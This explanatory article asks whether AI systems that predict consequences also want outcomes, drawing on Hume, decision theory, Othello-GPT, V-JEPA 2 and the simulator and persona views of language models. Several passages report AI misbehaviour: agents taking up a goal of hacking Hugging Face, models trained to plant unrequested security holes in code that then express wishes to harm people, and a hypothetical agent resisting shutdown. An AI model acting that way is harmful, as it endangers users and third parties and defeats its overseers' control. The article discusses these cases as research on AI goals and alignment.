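# Representing consequences versus being moved by them in predictive AI systems

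## Knowing what will happen and preferring that it happen

A predictive AI system is a program trained to assign accurate probabilities to data or events, such as the next word of a text, whether it will rain, or the outcome of a medical treatment. Having a world model, which is an internal representation of how the world works, including what would follow from different actions, helps such a system predict well across many situations. The best-known predictive systems are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which learn a good deal about which actions lead to which results from a huge body of human writing.

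Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI, disagree about how far a program that can predict outcomes is from one that pursues them. A program may represent in detail how to win a chess game, cure an infection or empty a bank account. Some hold that nothing in the representation inclines the program towards any of these outcomes. Others reply that an inclination is easy to add, through further training or an instruction typed by a user. Engineers could build a machine that knows an enormous amount and pursues nothing if understanding and preference can be kept separate in practice. If they are separable only in theory, a knowledgeable predictor would need little change to become an agent, meaning a system that selects actions to bring something about.

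### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The philosophical half of the argument is much older than computers. Its standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man walks round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. Suppose both have "butter" on them, but the basket holds margarine. The shopper has bought the wrong thing and corrects his mistake by changing what is in the basket, while the detective has recorded the wrong thing and corrects his by changing the list.

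Philosophers call this difference between the two lists "direction of fit". Anscombe's example predates the label, as Michael Thompson notes in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on her (1998), and her own subject was intention and people's knowledge of what they are doing. Later writers applied the example to belief and desire. A belief is like the detective's list because the belief is at fault if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is like the shopper's because a mismatch gives the person something to do. Nobody could tell the lists apart by reading them, since the difference lies in how each is used.

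The idea that people need a desire as well as a belief in order to act goes back to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. On his account, people use reason to discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and he uses arithmetic only to work out what sum will pay them. Someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect has no reason to act on learning that one produces the other. Hume therefore says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his best-known example, someone who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratch on the finger would be making no error of reasoning.

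Hume thought that knowledge can change desire. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it does not, and people drop a plan when they learn that it will not work. Facts change what people want as a means to something they already want.

Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) is the best-known modern defence of the view. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise its thesis: every motivating reason, the kind that explains why somebody acted, consists of a belief paired with a desire. For example, a man keeps standing on your foot because he wants to hurt you and believes that this hurts. Smith later tried to replace the metaphor of fit with a difference in function, in a 1994 passage that Sobel and Copp quote and then attack in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). If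 someone who believes that a window is shut, and wants it to be shut, sees that it is open, the belief tends to vanish, but the desire tends to stay and disposes her to shut it.

*The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law, 2007) sets out and rejects a short argument based on the two directions of fit. The argument is that states of knowing are meant to fit the world, while states of motivation are meant to make the world fit them, and that no single state can have both directions of fit, so no state of knowing is a state of motivation.

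Philip Pettit's reply to Smith, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), appeared in the same journal within the year and denied that the argument had settled the matter. Sobel and Copp object to the definitions of belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry, so contrary appearances do not always remove a belief. Requiring that the driver accept what she sees would make the definition circular, because accepting it is already believing it. A desire can also disappear when the facts go against it, as when a fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts to lose. Law disputes the premise that no state can have both directions of fit. Suppose someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it. The evidence is a reason to drop the belief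 and the money is a reason to keep it, so two different standards apply to one state.

These objections seriously weaken the definition, but they do less damage to the distinction that the AI debate needs, because representing an outcome and motivating action are still two functions even if one state can perform both. More usefully, Law reports in his paper that Humeans readily accept that anyone who comes to believe the building is on fire will at once be motivated to leave, and that this link may be very hard to break. They deny only that the link is necessary, since a person who did not mind burning could hold the same belief and stay.

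### World model, utility and policy

Decision theory, the mathematics of choice, turns belief and desire into separate objects. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, lays them out in the standard way. The core of a world model is a rule

P(next state | state, action),

which gives, for every situation and every action, the probability of each situation that might come next. (For a system that sees the world only in part, Levine adds the probability of each observation in each state.) A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, higher for those the system prefers. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the system has seen and done so far. To get a policy from the other two, take each action, multiply the utility of every outcome by its probability under that action, add up the products, and choose the action with the largest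 total. That total is the action's expected utility.

Suppose a program must choose between action A, which leads to a win with probability 0.8, and action B, which leads to a win with probability 0.1. A loss is worth zero, and only the value of a win varies.

| Utility of a win | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | A |
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | B |
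| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither favoured |

The world model is the same in all three rows. A line of algebra shows why it cannot decide the matter. The expected utility of A minus that of B is

(0.8 − 0.1) × (utility of a win − utility of a loss).

The first bracket comes from the world model and the second from the utility function. The first gives how much the choice affects the outcome, and here it also shows that A is the way to win. The second determines whether winning counts for or against an action. If the second is zero, even a perfectly accurate first bracket won't produce a choice. The size of the utilities hardly matters. Levine states a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern that multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change preferences, so +1 can stand for any utility that ranks a win above a loss.

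A system's knowledge or its goal can be faulty while the other is fine. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, the drone will leave the pizza on a highway if its map mislabels the highway as the delivery address.

The bottom row of the table is easy to misread, because a program that must output something may output any action, perhaps the first on its list. If that action is A, the program wins eight times in ten, and an observer might well conclude that it wants to win. Even a deliberate choice of A doesn't establish a program's goal, since a program that has the probabilities the wrong way round and is built to lose will also choose A. Levine makes the general point that the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.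 Levine also presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that covers the case where the goal is known. If an agent keeps scoring well on a known utility while experimenters alter its surroundings in many ways, its choices determine an approximate causal model of those surroundings. Under those conditions, competent pursuit of a goal implies a world model, but the theorem does not show that having a model implies having a goal.

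Predictions and preferences can be distinct even when they share a mathematical form. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over observations, just as a prediction is. A creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold "surprising" and puts on a coat. The system still has two distributions, one for what it expects and one for what it aims at. Levine notes that if a designer replaced the goal distribution with the predictive one, a system acting to minimise surprise would head for the most predictable place it could find, a dark and quiet room. That would be a preference of a sort, but it would come from the rule for choosing actions, since a system that only displayed its predictions could make the same ones without having the preference.

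### How a language model is built

The first stage of building a language model is pre-training, in which engineers train a neural network to predict the next piece of a fixed body of data. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the values to make the token that did come next more probable. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, which is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and about 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. For a given probability, the penalty is the same whether the token reports a rescue or a drowning, though this fact about the scoring doesn't settle what the network becomes through training.

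Further training turns the base model into an assistant. Levine lists training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, training to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a procedure scores their consequences, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Levine warns that this often does not make the model want a high score, especially when it meets conditions unlike those of its training.

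The last stage adds a scaffold and leaves the network itself unchanged. A scaffold is ordinary code that gives the model a task, calls it repeatedly and carries out the actions it writes. For example, when the model writes a request to search for flights, the code runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The first chatbots stopped after answering, but language models with a scaffold can browse the web, run programs and carry out long projects.

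### Three senses of "wanting"

People who argue over whether a predictive AI system wants anything often mean different things by "want". Some mean an internal state that represents a goal and drives the choice of action, much as a shopping list guides what a shopper buys. A chess program that scores positions by how close they are to victory and plays the move with the best score contains something of this kind, and its programmers can identify it.

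Others use "wanting" in a behavioural sense, to mean bringing about the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever the internal mechanism. This is close to what the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls action-based theories of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Philosophers object that such theories do not distinguish desiring a thing from judging it good, since the judgement may produce the same actions, but this matters little to someone worried about what a machine will do. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees and can be tested by changing the surroundings. A thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature through a cold night, but if its output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, as in Levine's example, it will chill the room further every time the temperature drops.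 The program that wins by picking the first action on its list fails a similar test once someone reorders the list.

Representing a result and reliably producing it can occur separately. A system might represent a goal but have no means of acting on it, or it might reliably reach the same result through many separate habits without representing that result anywhere.

Others use "want" to mean felt desire, the experience of longing or dread. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* points out that philosophers often use "desire" more broadly, for any state that motivates. Hume already allowed for "calm" passions, such as kindness to children, that people know more by their effects than by any feeling. Whether a machine could feel a desire is a question about consciousness. The debate about predictors concerns the first two senses, and a machine could want something in either of them without feeling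 anything.

### The inertness claim and two replies

The disputed claim, called the inertness claim, is that an accurate model of consequences does not by itself supply a preference among them. In the notation above, the same rule P(next state | state, action) is compatible with a utility function that favours some outcome, one that favours the opposite outcome, and a flat one that ranks all outcomes equally.

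In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a design on this claim. They work at LawZero, an organisation building a predictor meant to have no goals, and they hold that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. They compare such a predictor to the laws of physics, which predict what will happen next without favouring any outcome. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree. In their terms, a system becomes goal-directed when it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another with all else equal. The flat row of the table shows the symmetrical case, in which there is no such preference.

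The claim is hard to fault logically, but it is quite narrow. It leaves open whether a system with a world model also has preferences. "Can be disentangled" describes what is possible, which may not be true of a particular trained network. Both of the main replies rely on this difference.

One reply is that training supplies the goal. After training a model to predict, developers reward some results over others, and doing this for long enough may leave the network with a lasting tendency to bring about the rewarded results. The other reply is that the prompt and the scaffold supply the goal, so the network need not change. Someone writes down an objective, the model predicts what a capable person with that objective would do next, and the surrounding code does it. The objective can also come from another AI agent. Levine recounts that this happened in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents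 took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Fornasiere and colleagues grant the premise of both replies. They write that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor but "can easily be given goal-directedness" by a scaffold, by instruction training or by reinforcement learning. Their answer is to restrict how people may use the predictor and to train it so that no update depends on the effects of its predictions, a property they call consequence invariance. Neither reply requires knowledge to produce a preference by itself. It is enough that goal-directedness is nearly always readily available, just as the belief that a building is on fire gets people out because they nearly always want to be safe.

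## The view that a world model supplies no preferences

Defenders of the inertness claim usually start from the fact that one world model can serve any number of goals. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, changing the utility of a win from +1 to −1 reversed the decision while the model stayed the same. Changing the utilities can reverse the choice between any two actions whose predicted results differ, so a more detailed or accurate model would never determine which one the system prefers.

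A world model does rule out some preferences between actions. If two actions give every outcome the same probability, a system that ranks only outcomes has no grounds for choosing between them. If an action amounts to tossing a fair coin to choose between two others, its expected utility is halfway between theirs, so no utility function makes it better than both. An accurate world model therefore limits which choices are consistent with each other, but it doesn't determine how to rank outcomes.

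Engineers rely on world models supplying no preferences. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, explains that a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has to relearn its behaviour from scratch when its task changes. A system with a separate world model can keep what it knows about how things work and take on a new goal or reward function. A world model with strong preferences of its own would be less useful for changing tasks.

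### What pre-training rewards

Compatibility with every goal says little about what a particular trained network contains, so defenders also appeal to how pre-training works. For a training text x₁, x₂, …, x_T and a network with adjustable values θ, the penalties for the individual tokens add up to the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −[log p_θ(x₁) + log p_θ(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p_θ(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

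No term in the training loss measures the effects of an output, and the outputs do not affect the next input. If a text reads "the bridge held" and the network had put nearly all its probability on "collapsed", the loss is large, and the network then has to predict what follows "held".

The network computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, next-token training raises its score in proportion to 1 − p when that token came next and lowers it in proportion to p when it did not. In reinforcement learning, the size of the change depends instead on the reward that follows the model's own output.

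A network that overestimates the probability of welcome outcomes has a higher loss. Suppose that in hospital reports of a certain type, 70% of patients recover and 30% die. A network that gives "recovered" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61 on that word, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.76. Matching the frequencies in the data gives the lowest loss, so training works against overestimating the probability of any outcome, welcome or unwelcome.

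A network's computation at later positions in a text can use its internal activations at earlier positions, so training also shapes the earlier computation to help with later predictions. The network may therefore prepare for later text, but it cannot change that text to make it easier to predict, because the text is already written.

### A network that tracks a game without trying to win

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues examined whether a network trained in this way forms a world model. They used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

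The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They gave it no board and no rules. After training, the move that the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. Memory alone cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

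To test whether the network tracked the board, researchers trained probes, small separate programs that use the network's activations to predict what is on each square. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the same type of probe on a network with random weights.

A probe can decode information from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play.

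A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, did much worse, with errors above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, as the earlier probe had been trained to detect. Linear probes trained on the network's own distinction were up to 99.6% accurate. They could also change a disc's recorded owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the change.

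"Mine" in this scheme switches sides after every move, so the network does not consistently favour one player. It also does not favour moves that help either player win, because its training games consist of random legal moves. When players choose at random among ten legal moves, the best prediction gives each move a probability of 0.1, even if one of them loses the game. A network that favoured strong moves would have a higher loss. Predicting the next move requires information about the board, which determines the legal moves, but not about who is ahead.

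Othello-GPT produces legal moves from almost any position, so someone could fairly say that it "wants" to make them in the behavioural sense. This use of "want" describes a regularity in the network's outputs and does not concern how the game ends.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on four-fifths of a set of roughly 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing. It made illegal moves 5.17% of the time, more often than the version trained on random games, probably because it had far less data. They then tested which squares affected each network's choices. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the chosen move legal. In the championship network many other squares mattered too, as they do for expert players, and Li and colleagues describe it as having learned to make strategically good moves. Both networks had the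 same loss function, but the championship network was predicting the moves of people who were presumably trying to win, and this caused the difference. A loss that doesn't depend on the effects of a network's outputs can therefore still produce outputs that tend towards a particular effect, if the data come from people who were aiming at it.

Later studies have tested the evidence for this board representation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, is more sceptical about what probe scores mean. A program that records who placed each disc but ignores every capture gets 80% of squares right. The linear black-or-white probe gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence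 that the network tracks captures. The mine-or-yours probe gets 99%, against a baseline of 81% for the same task, which closes 92% of the gap to a perfect score.

Nanda and colleagues raise a different doubt. From about the middle of a game onwards, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. It may be using simpler rules when few empty squares are left. Altering its internal representation of the board late in the game still changes the moves as expected, so the network seems to combine a board model with shortcuts.

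An untidy world model does little to weaken the inertness claim. The claim requires only that a system represent a situation, use the representation to choose its outputs, and have no tendency to bring about one result of the game over another. Othello-GPT meets these conditions, but it is a small network in a tiny world, and predicting its training data did not require it to represent winning. A harder test would use a network that can tell good outcomes from bad ones.

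### A robot that needs a picture of its goal

A robotics project at Meta separates knowledge from goals in a system that acts on physical objects. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. The network learned to fill in missing parts of a clip using its own internal summary of each frame, called an embedding, rather than pixel by pixel.

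The researchers then froze that network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given a frame and a movement of the arm, it predicts the embedding of the next frame. Its loss was the distance between this prediction and the real embedding. The training videos included both failed and successful attempts, with no labels indicating which were which or what the operator had been trying to do.

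The trained model could predict what a movement would do, but it had no way of choosing one. To make the arm act, the researchers added a photograph of the desired result and a planner. The planner gives every candidate sequence of movements a0, a1, … a cost:

cost = distance(predicted embedding after the movements, embedding of the goal photograph)

The planner tries hundreds of sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, generates similar ones and repeats this several times. The arm carries out the first movement of the best sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again. Given a different photograph, the planner uses the same network to move the arm somewhere else. If someone reversed the sign of the cost, the planner would look for movements that took the scene as far as possible from the photograph.

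Assran and colleagues ran the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos and tried each task ten times in each laboratory.

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and place it | 80% | 65% |

The arm also reached an empty position in every trial. The other figures are rough because there were so few trials, and oddly, the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the cup than at merely grasping it. For the pick-and-place task, the experimenters provided two intermediate photographs and a final one, and the program switched to the next photograph after a fixed number of steps, so even the division of the task into stages came from outside the model.

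Planning over longer periods is difficult because errors build up from one prediction to the next and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, write that the ability of such models to support planning "remains limited". To address this, they train the embeddings so that the distance between two situations approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. This blurs the line between model and goal, because training now shapes the model's representation of the world to suit the pursuit of goals. The model still supplies no preference for any destination, much as a map marked with travel times does not determine where a driver goes. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) separates model and goal more strictly. Its world model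 stays fixed throughout the experiments, and the goal image is used only in the cost function that selects a plan.

Yann LeCun, a co-author of both *V-JEPA 2* and the paper by Destrade and colleagues, had already proposed a complete AI design with this division. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans*, the world model simulates the relevant part of the world, and a separate cost module computes a single number for the system's "discomfort". One part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and registers things such as damage or violations of built-in rules. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A talk by LeCun (2022) describes the intrinsic cost as containing "hard-wired drives". An actor module proposes actions for the system to assess.

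A system built to this design would have goals, since it would act to keep its discomfort low. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of the proposal, focuses on the intrinsic cost module and argues that the system would be controllable and kind only if someone solved a hard problem in designing that module. Engineers who keep the world model separate know where to put the goal, but they still have to work out how to write a good one.

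### Drexler and Sutton on what AI systems want

Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) extends the argument from the loss function to AI development as a whole. Drexler, an engineer who has long favoured organising AI as a set of services, thinks people expect machines to have drives because every intelligence they have known evolved. An animal that dies leaves no more descendants, so natural selection built self-preservation into animals at every level. AI developers select network parameters, designs and training methods for how well the system performs tasks, not for whether it keeps itself going.

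Drexler concludes that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He uses this to counter the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Drexler replies that the argument applies only to systems that act on a final goal, and a system may reason about final goals, even very well, without acting on any.

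Drexler's claim is weaker than his title suggests. He grants that language models learn from human text how people pursue power and try to survive, and can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them. In a note, he lists other routes to goal-directed behaviour, including reinforcement learning, designs that maintain goals over time, and commercial pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks developers can deal with it through training, design and governance. He accepts that developers could give AI systems drives, deliberately or otherwise, but denies that drives come automatically with intelligence.

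Drexler also compares AI development with the breeding of domestic animals, which people select for usefulness. This comparison partly undermines his argument. Breeders who wanted good sheepdogs produced dogs with a strong urge to herd, and these dogs will try to herd children if there are no sheep. Selection for usefulness can create drives when drives are useful, and those drives can take forms that the people selecting did not intend. His argument is stronger against an inborn will to survive than against goals in general.

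Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a related point in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a goal about the world, because the model's predictions do not influence which tokens arrive. The loss function shows the same feature of pre-training. Sutton considers it a serious defect because he regards pursuing goals as essential to intelligence.

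Sutton also doubts that language models have a world model in the relevant sense. He says they predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Othello-GPT suggests the contrast is less sharp, since it came to track the board by predicting which moves players would write down. But this result doesn't show that a model of human text tracks the wider world equally well.

Patel later answered Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, with episodes one token long. The comparison is reasonable, since one can treat each prediction as an action and its accuracy as a reward. But if the episode ends after one token, nothing that happens later counts towards the reward. Patel's description therefore gives the model a goal of a sort, but a goal that doesn't depend on what the model's outputs lead to.

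### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

The argument so far assumes that knowing something and being moved by it are different. Some philosophers deny this for certain beliefs. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel considers someone who knows that he will need to speak Italian in a few weeks. Nagel thinks that recognising this future reason can be enough to make him start learning now. We may say that he wants to prepare, but on Nagel's account this desire results from the recognition and need not have existed beforehand. John McDowell argues in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) that a kind person can be moved simply by how she sees a situation, and that anyone who is not moved by it does not see it the same way.

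The rule P(next state | state, action) predicts what will follow an action. It can include the fact that a patient will die without treatment, but it does not include whether this is a reason to treat her. If Nagel or McDowell is right, some human knowledge motivates people without a separate desire, but the beliefs they have in mind are about reasons and about what a situation calls for, which the rule leaves out.

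Language models complicate this because they also learn to predict sentences about right and wrong. A model may accurately represent that people call cruelty wrong, but this is still information about people, like an anthropologist's knowledge of a taboo she does not share. McDowell's view would apply only if the model made the moral judgement itself, and accurately predicting what people say doesn't establish that it does.

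David Lewis's *Desire as Belief* (1988) argues against a more precise proposal, that desiring something is the same thing as believing it to be good. Let A be some state of affairs and G the proposition that A would be good. Under the proposal, the strength of a rational person's desire for A, written V(A), always equals the probability P(G) that she gives to G. In a simplified version, outcomes have a value of 1 if they are good and 0 if they are not.

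In decision theory, V(A) is an average over the ways A could come true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning that A is true leaves those weights unchanged, so V(A) does not change. If V(A) always equals P(G), then learning A must not change P(G) either, so A and G must be independent. They must also stay independent whatever else she learns, and the proposal cannot meet this requirement.

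Suppose A and G are independent and each has probability 1/2. The four combinations (both true, only A, only G, neither) then have probability 1/4 each, and V(A) and P(G) both equal 1/2. She now learns that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out the last combination and leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each. G is true in two of them, so P(G) rises to 2/3. But G is true in only half of the cases in which A is true, so V(A) stays at 1/2. Her belief that A would be good has therefore grown stronger without strengthening a rational desire for A.

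Huw Price replied in 1989 that desire might instead equal the probability of G given A, which stays at 1/2 in this example. Lewis's argument is also compatible with certain beliefs reliably causing certain desires. It counts against the idea that a desire is just another belief, one that a sufficiently complete set of beliefs would have to contain.

### Systems that contain a world model and a goal

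A system with a world model may still have a goal. We can't infer from a system's accurate flood predictions either that it wants a flood or that it is indifferent to one.

The loss function doesn't close this gap, because it scores only predictions, and very different internal processes can produce the same predictions. One network might compute the probabilities directly, while another might pursue some aim of its own and predict accurately because doing so serves that aim. If their predictions on the training data match, pre-training gives them the same score. It would be surprising if training built the second network, since the extra machinery wouldn't improve its score, but it remains possible. The hospital example has the same limit, because training corrects a lean towards recovery only where it affects predictions on the training data.

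It also matters whether people are talking about the world model or the whole robot. V-JEPA 2-AC, the world model, has no preference among arrangements of the objects in front of it. The robot combines that model with a planner and a photograph of the goal. It moves a cup to a chosen place and corrects its course when a movement goes slightly wrong, so it wants the cup there in the behavioural sense. Knowing that the network inside has no preferences would be of little use to someone standing in the arm's way.

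A language model's training data is another source of goals. One version of Othello-GPT was trained on random moves, and another on championship games, whose players wanted to win. Human text is far more like the championship games. People nearly always write to persuade, sell, explain or get something done, and predicting their next words well can require working out what they want and how they would try to get it.

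## The view that a language model has no goals but its characters do

A model that predicts human text has to track goals that often conflict. In a court transcript, the prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal, and a model that predicts both speakers could hardly share both aims. Many researchers conclude that the goals belong to the people and characters in the text, and that the model has none. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, is the best-known statement of this view.

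### The model as a law of physics

Janus begins with the ideal result of pre-training, a network whose probabilities match those of whatever process produced the text. Nobody could write that process down, because it includes everything that influences what people write, but a network can approximate it. Janus therefore treats the trained model as a learned rule for continuing any text.

A language model gives probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Pre-training never runs this loop. If a story has reached "She opened the", one run may draw "door" and go on to describe a hallway, while another draws "letter" and goes on to describe bad news. Janus calls the model a simulator because repeating this step plays out one possible course of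 events, and calls the things that appear in the text "simulacra", which include weather and furniture as well as characters.

The laws of physics apply equally to a rock rolling downhill and to a general planning a campaign. The general has goals, even though the laws governing his brain have none. It would also be a mistake to say that the laws of physics failed an exam because one student did, when another student obeying the same laws passed it. Janus thinks people make this mistake when they conclude from one bad answer that a model doesn't know something. The same model may give the right answer after a different opening text. LawZero's researchers use the physics comparison to describe a predictor without goals, whereas Janus uses it to explain how such a predictor can produce text full of goals.

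Janus draws from this a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any objective, well or badly, up to the limit of the model's abilities. The thesis builds on an older idea in AI safety, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If such agents are possible and their behavior is predictable in principle, then one predictor could simulate any of them. The thesis concerns what is possible for predictors in general, so a particular network may still be bad at predicting an agent unlike any in its training data.

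Some heavy users of these models describe them instead as agents that care only about playing roles. Janus objects that such an agent would have reasons to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and stop anyone from switching it off. Pre-training doesn't encourage any of these behaviors, since it never scores the consequences of the network's outputs. But Janus limits the claim to a network that has learned to do what its training rewards, which a low loss alone cannot show.

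### One model and three chess players

Suppose someone gives a base model three short stories that all stop just before White moves. In each, White can give checkmate at once, take a loose pawn, or put the queen where Black can capture it for nothing. The stories differ only in who is playing White: a grandmaster in a title match, a man who learned the rules last week, or a mother who wants her small son to win. The model's probabilities for each move might look like this (the numbers are invented).

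| White is | Checkmate | Takes the pawn | Gives away the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| a grandmaster | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| a novice | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| a mother who wants to lose | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The network's adjustable values are the same in every row. Predicting the mother takes a good deal of chess knowledge, because the model has to work out which moves lose and predict that she will play them, whereas it predicts that the grandmaster will avoid them. If her story continues, the same model will also predict her son's attempts to win. A model that is bad at chess would make all of these predictions less accurately, and its "grandmaster" would make blunders that no grandmaster makes.

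Most texts don't announce what a character is trying to do, so a good predictor has to allow for several possibilities. If c stands for the kind of player, an ideal predictor would compute

P(move | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(move | c, position),

adding up over the kinds of player. Suppose a story says only that Anna has White, and the text so far makes her a grandmaster with probability 0.5, a novice with probability 0.3 and someone who wants to lose with probability 0.2. The probability of checkmate is then 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.58.

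The program now randomly draws the move that gives away the queen, which had a probability of 0.19. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Anna wants to lose rises from 0.2 to 0.14 / 0.19, or about 0.74, and the probability that she is a grandmaster falls to about 0.03. The model will then mostly predict the moves of someone trying to lose, so one random draw has largely determined what Anna wants. A real network may not carry out this calculation explicitly, but it must do something with a similar result to predict such stories well.

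### From authors to the assistant

Jacob Andreas makes a narrower claim in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), one that includes the inference about Anna but not the comparison to physics. He argues that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of the text's likely author. The model's representation of those beliefs and goals then shapes how it continues the text, much as a person's intentions shape what she says.

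Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds apply a similar idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest treating a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can keep using words like "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them to the model. In the game of twenty questions, for example, a person has to stick to the object they thought of, but a chatbot that claims to have thought of one may not have chosen any. If someone reruns its last answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers. On the paper's account, the model maintains many possible characters at once, as it did with Anna before her move, without settling on one.

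The blogger nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025) starts from the observation that the AI assistant is an odd character to simulate, because when developers first wrote dialogues for one, there was nothing like it in a base model's training data. Developers specified a few traits, such as being helpful and harmless, and the model had to fill in the rest. Later models could draw on what people had written about earlier chatbots. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist argued that developers are creating a person whether they mean to or not, and that they do it carelessly when they think they are only adjusting a product. This adds a practical worry to Janus's account, because if developers never decide what a character wants, it may want something they wouldn't have chosen.

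In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn these ideas into a testable account. They work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and they acknowledge that others had the idea first. On their account, a model learns to simulate a wide range of characters in pre-training, and further training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) likewise report that models can represent many characters but typically default to an Assistant that developers cultivate after pre-training.

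Marks and colleagues also offer a theory of how further training changes the character. They argue that each training example is evidence about what kind of person the Assistant is, just as Anna's move was evidence about what kind of player she was. When researchers trained models to put security holes into code for users who hadn't asked for any, the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider malice did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in the school play.

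### Goals outside the character

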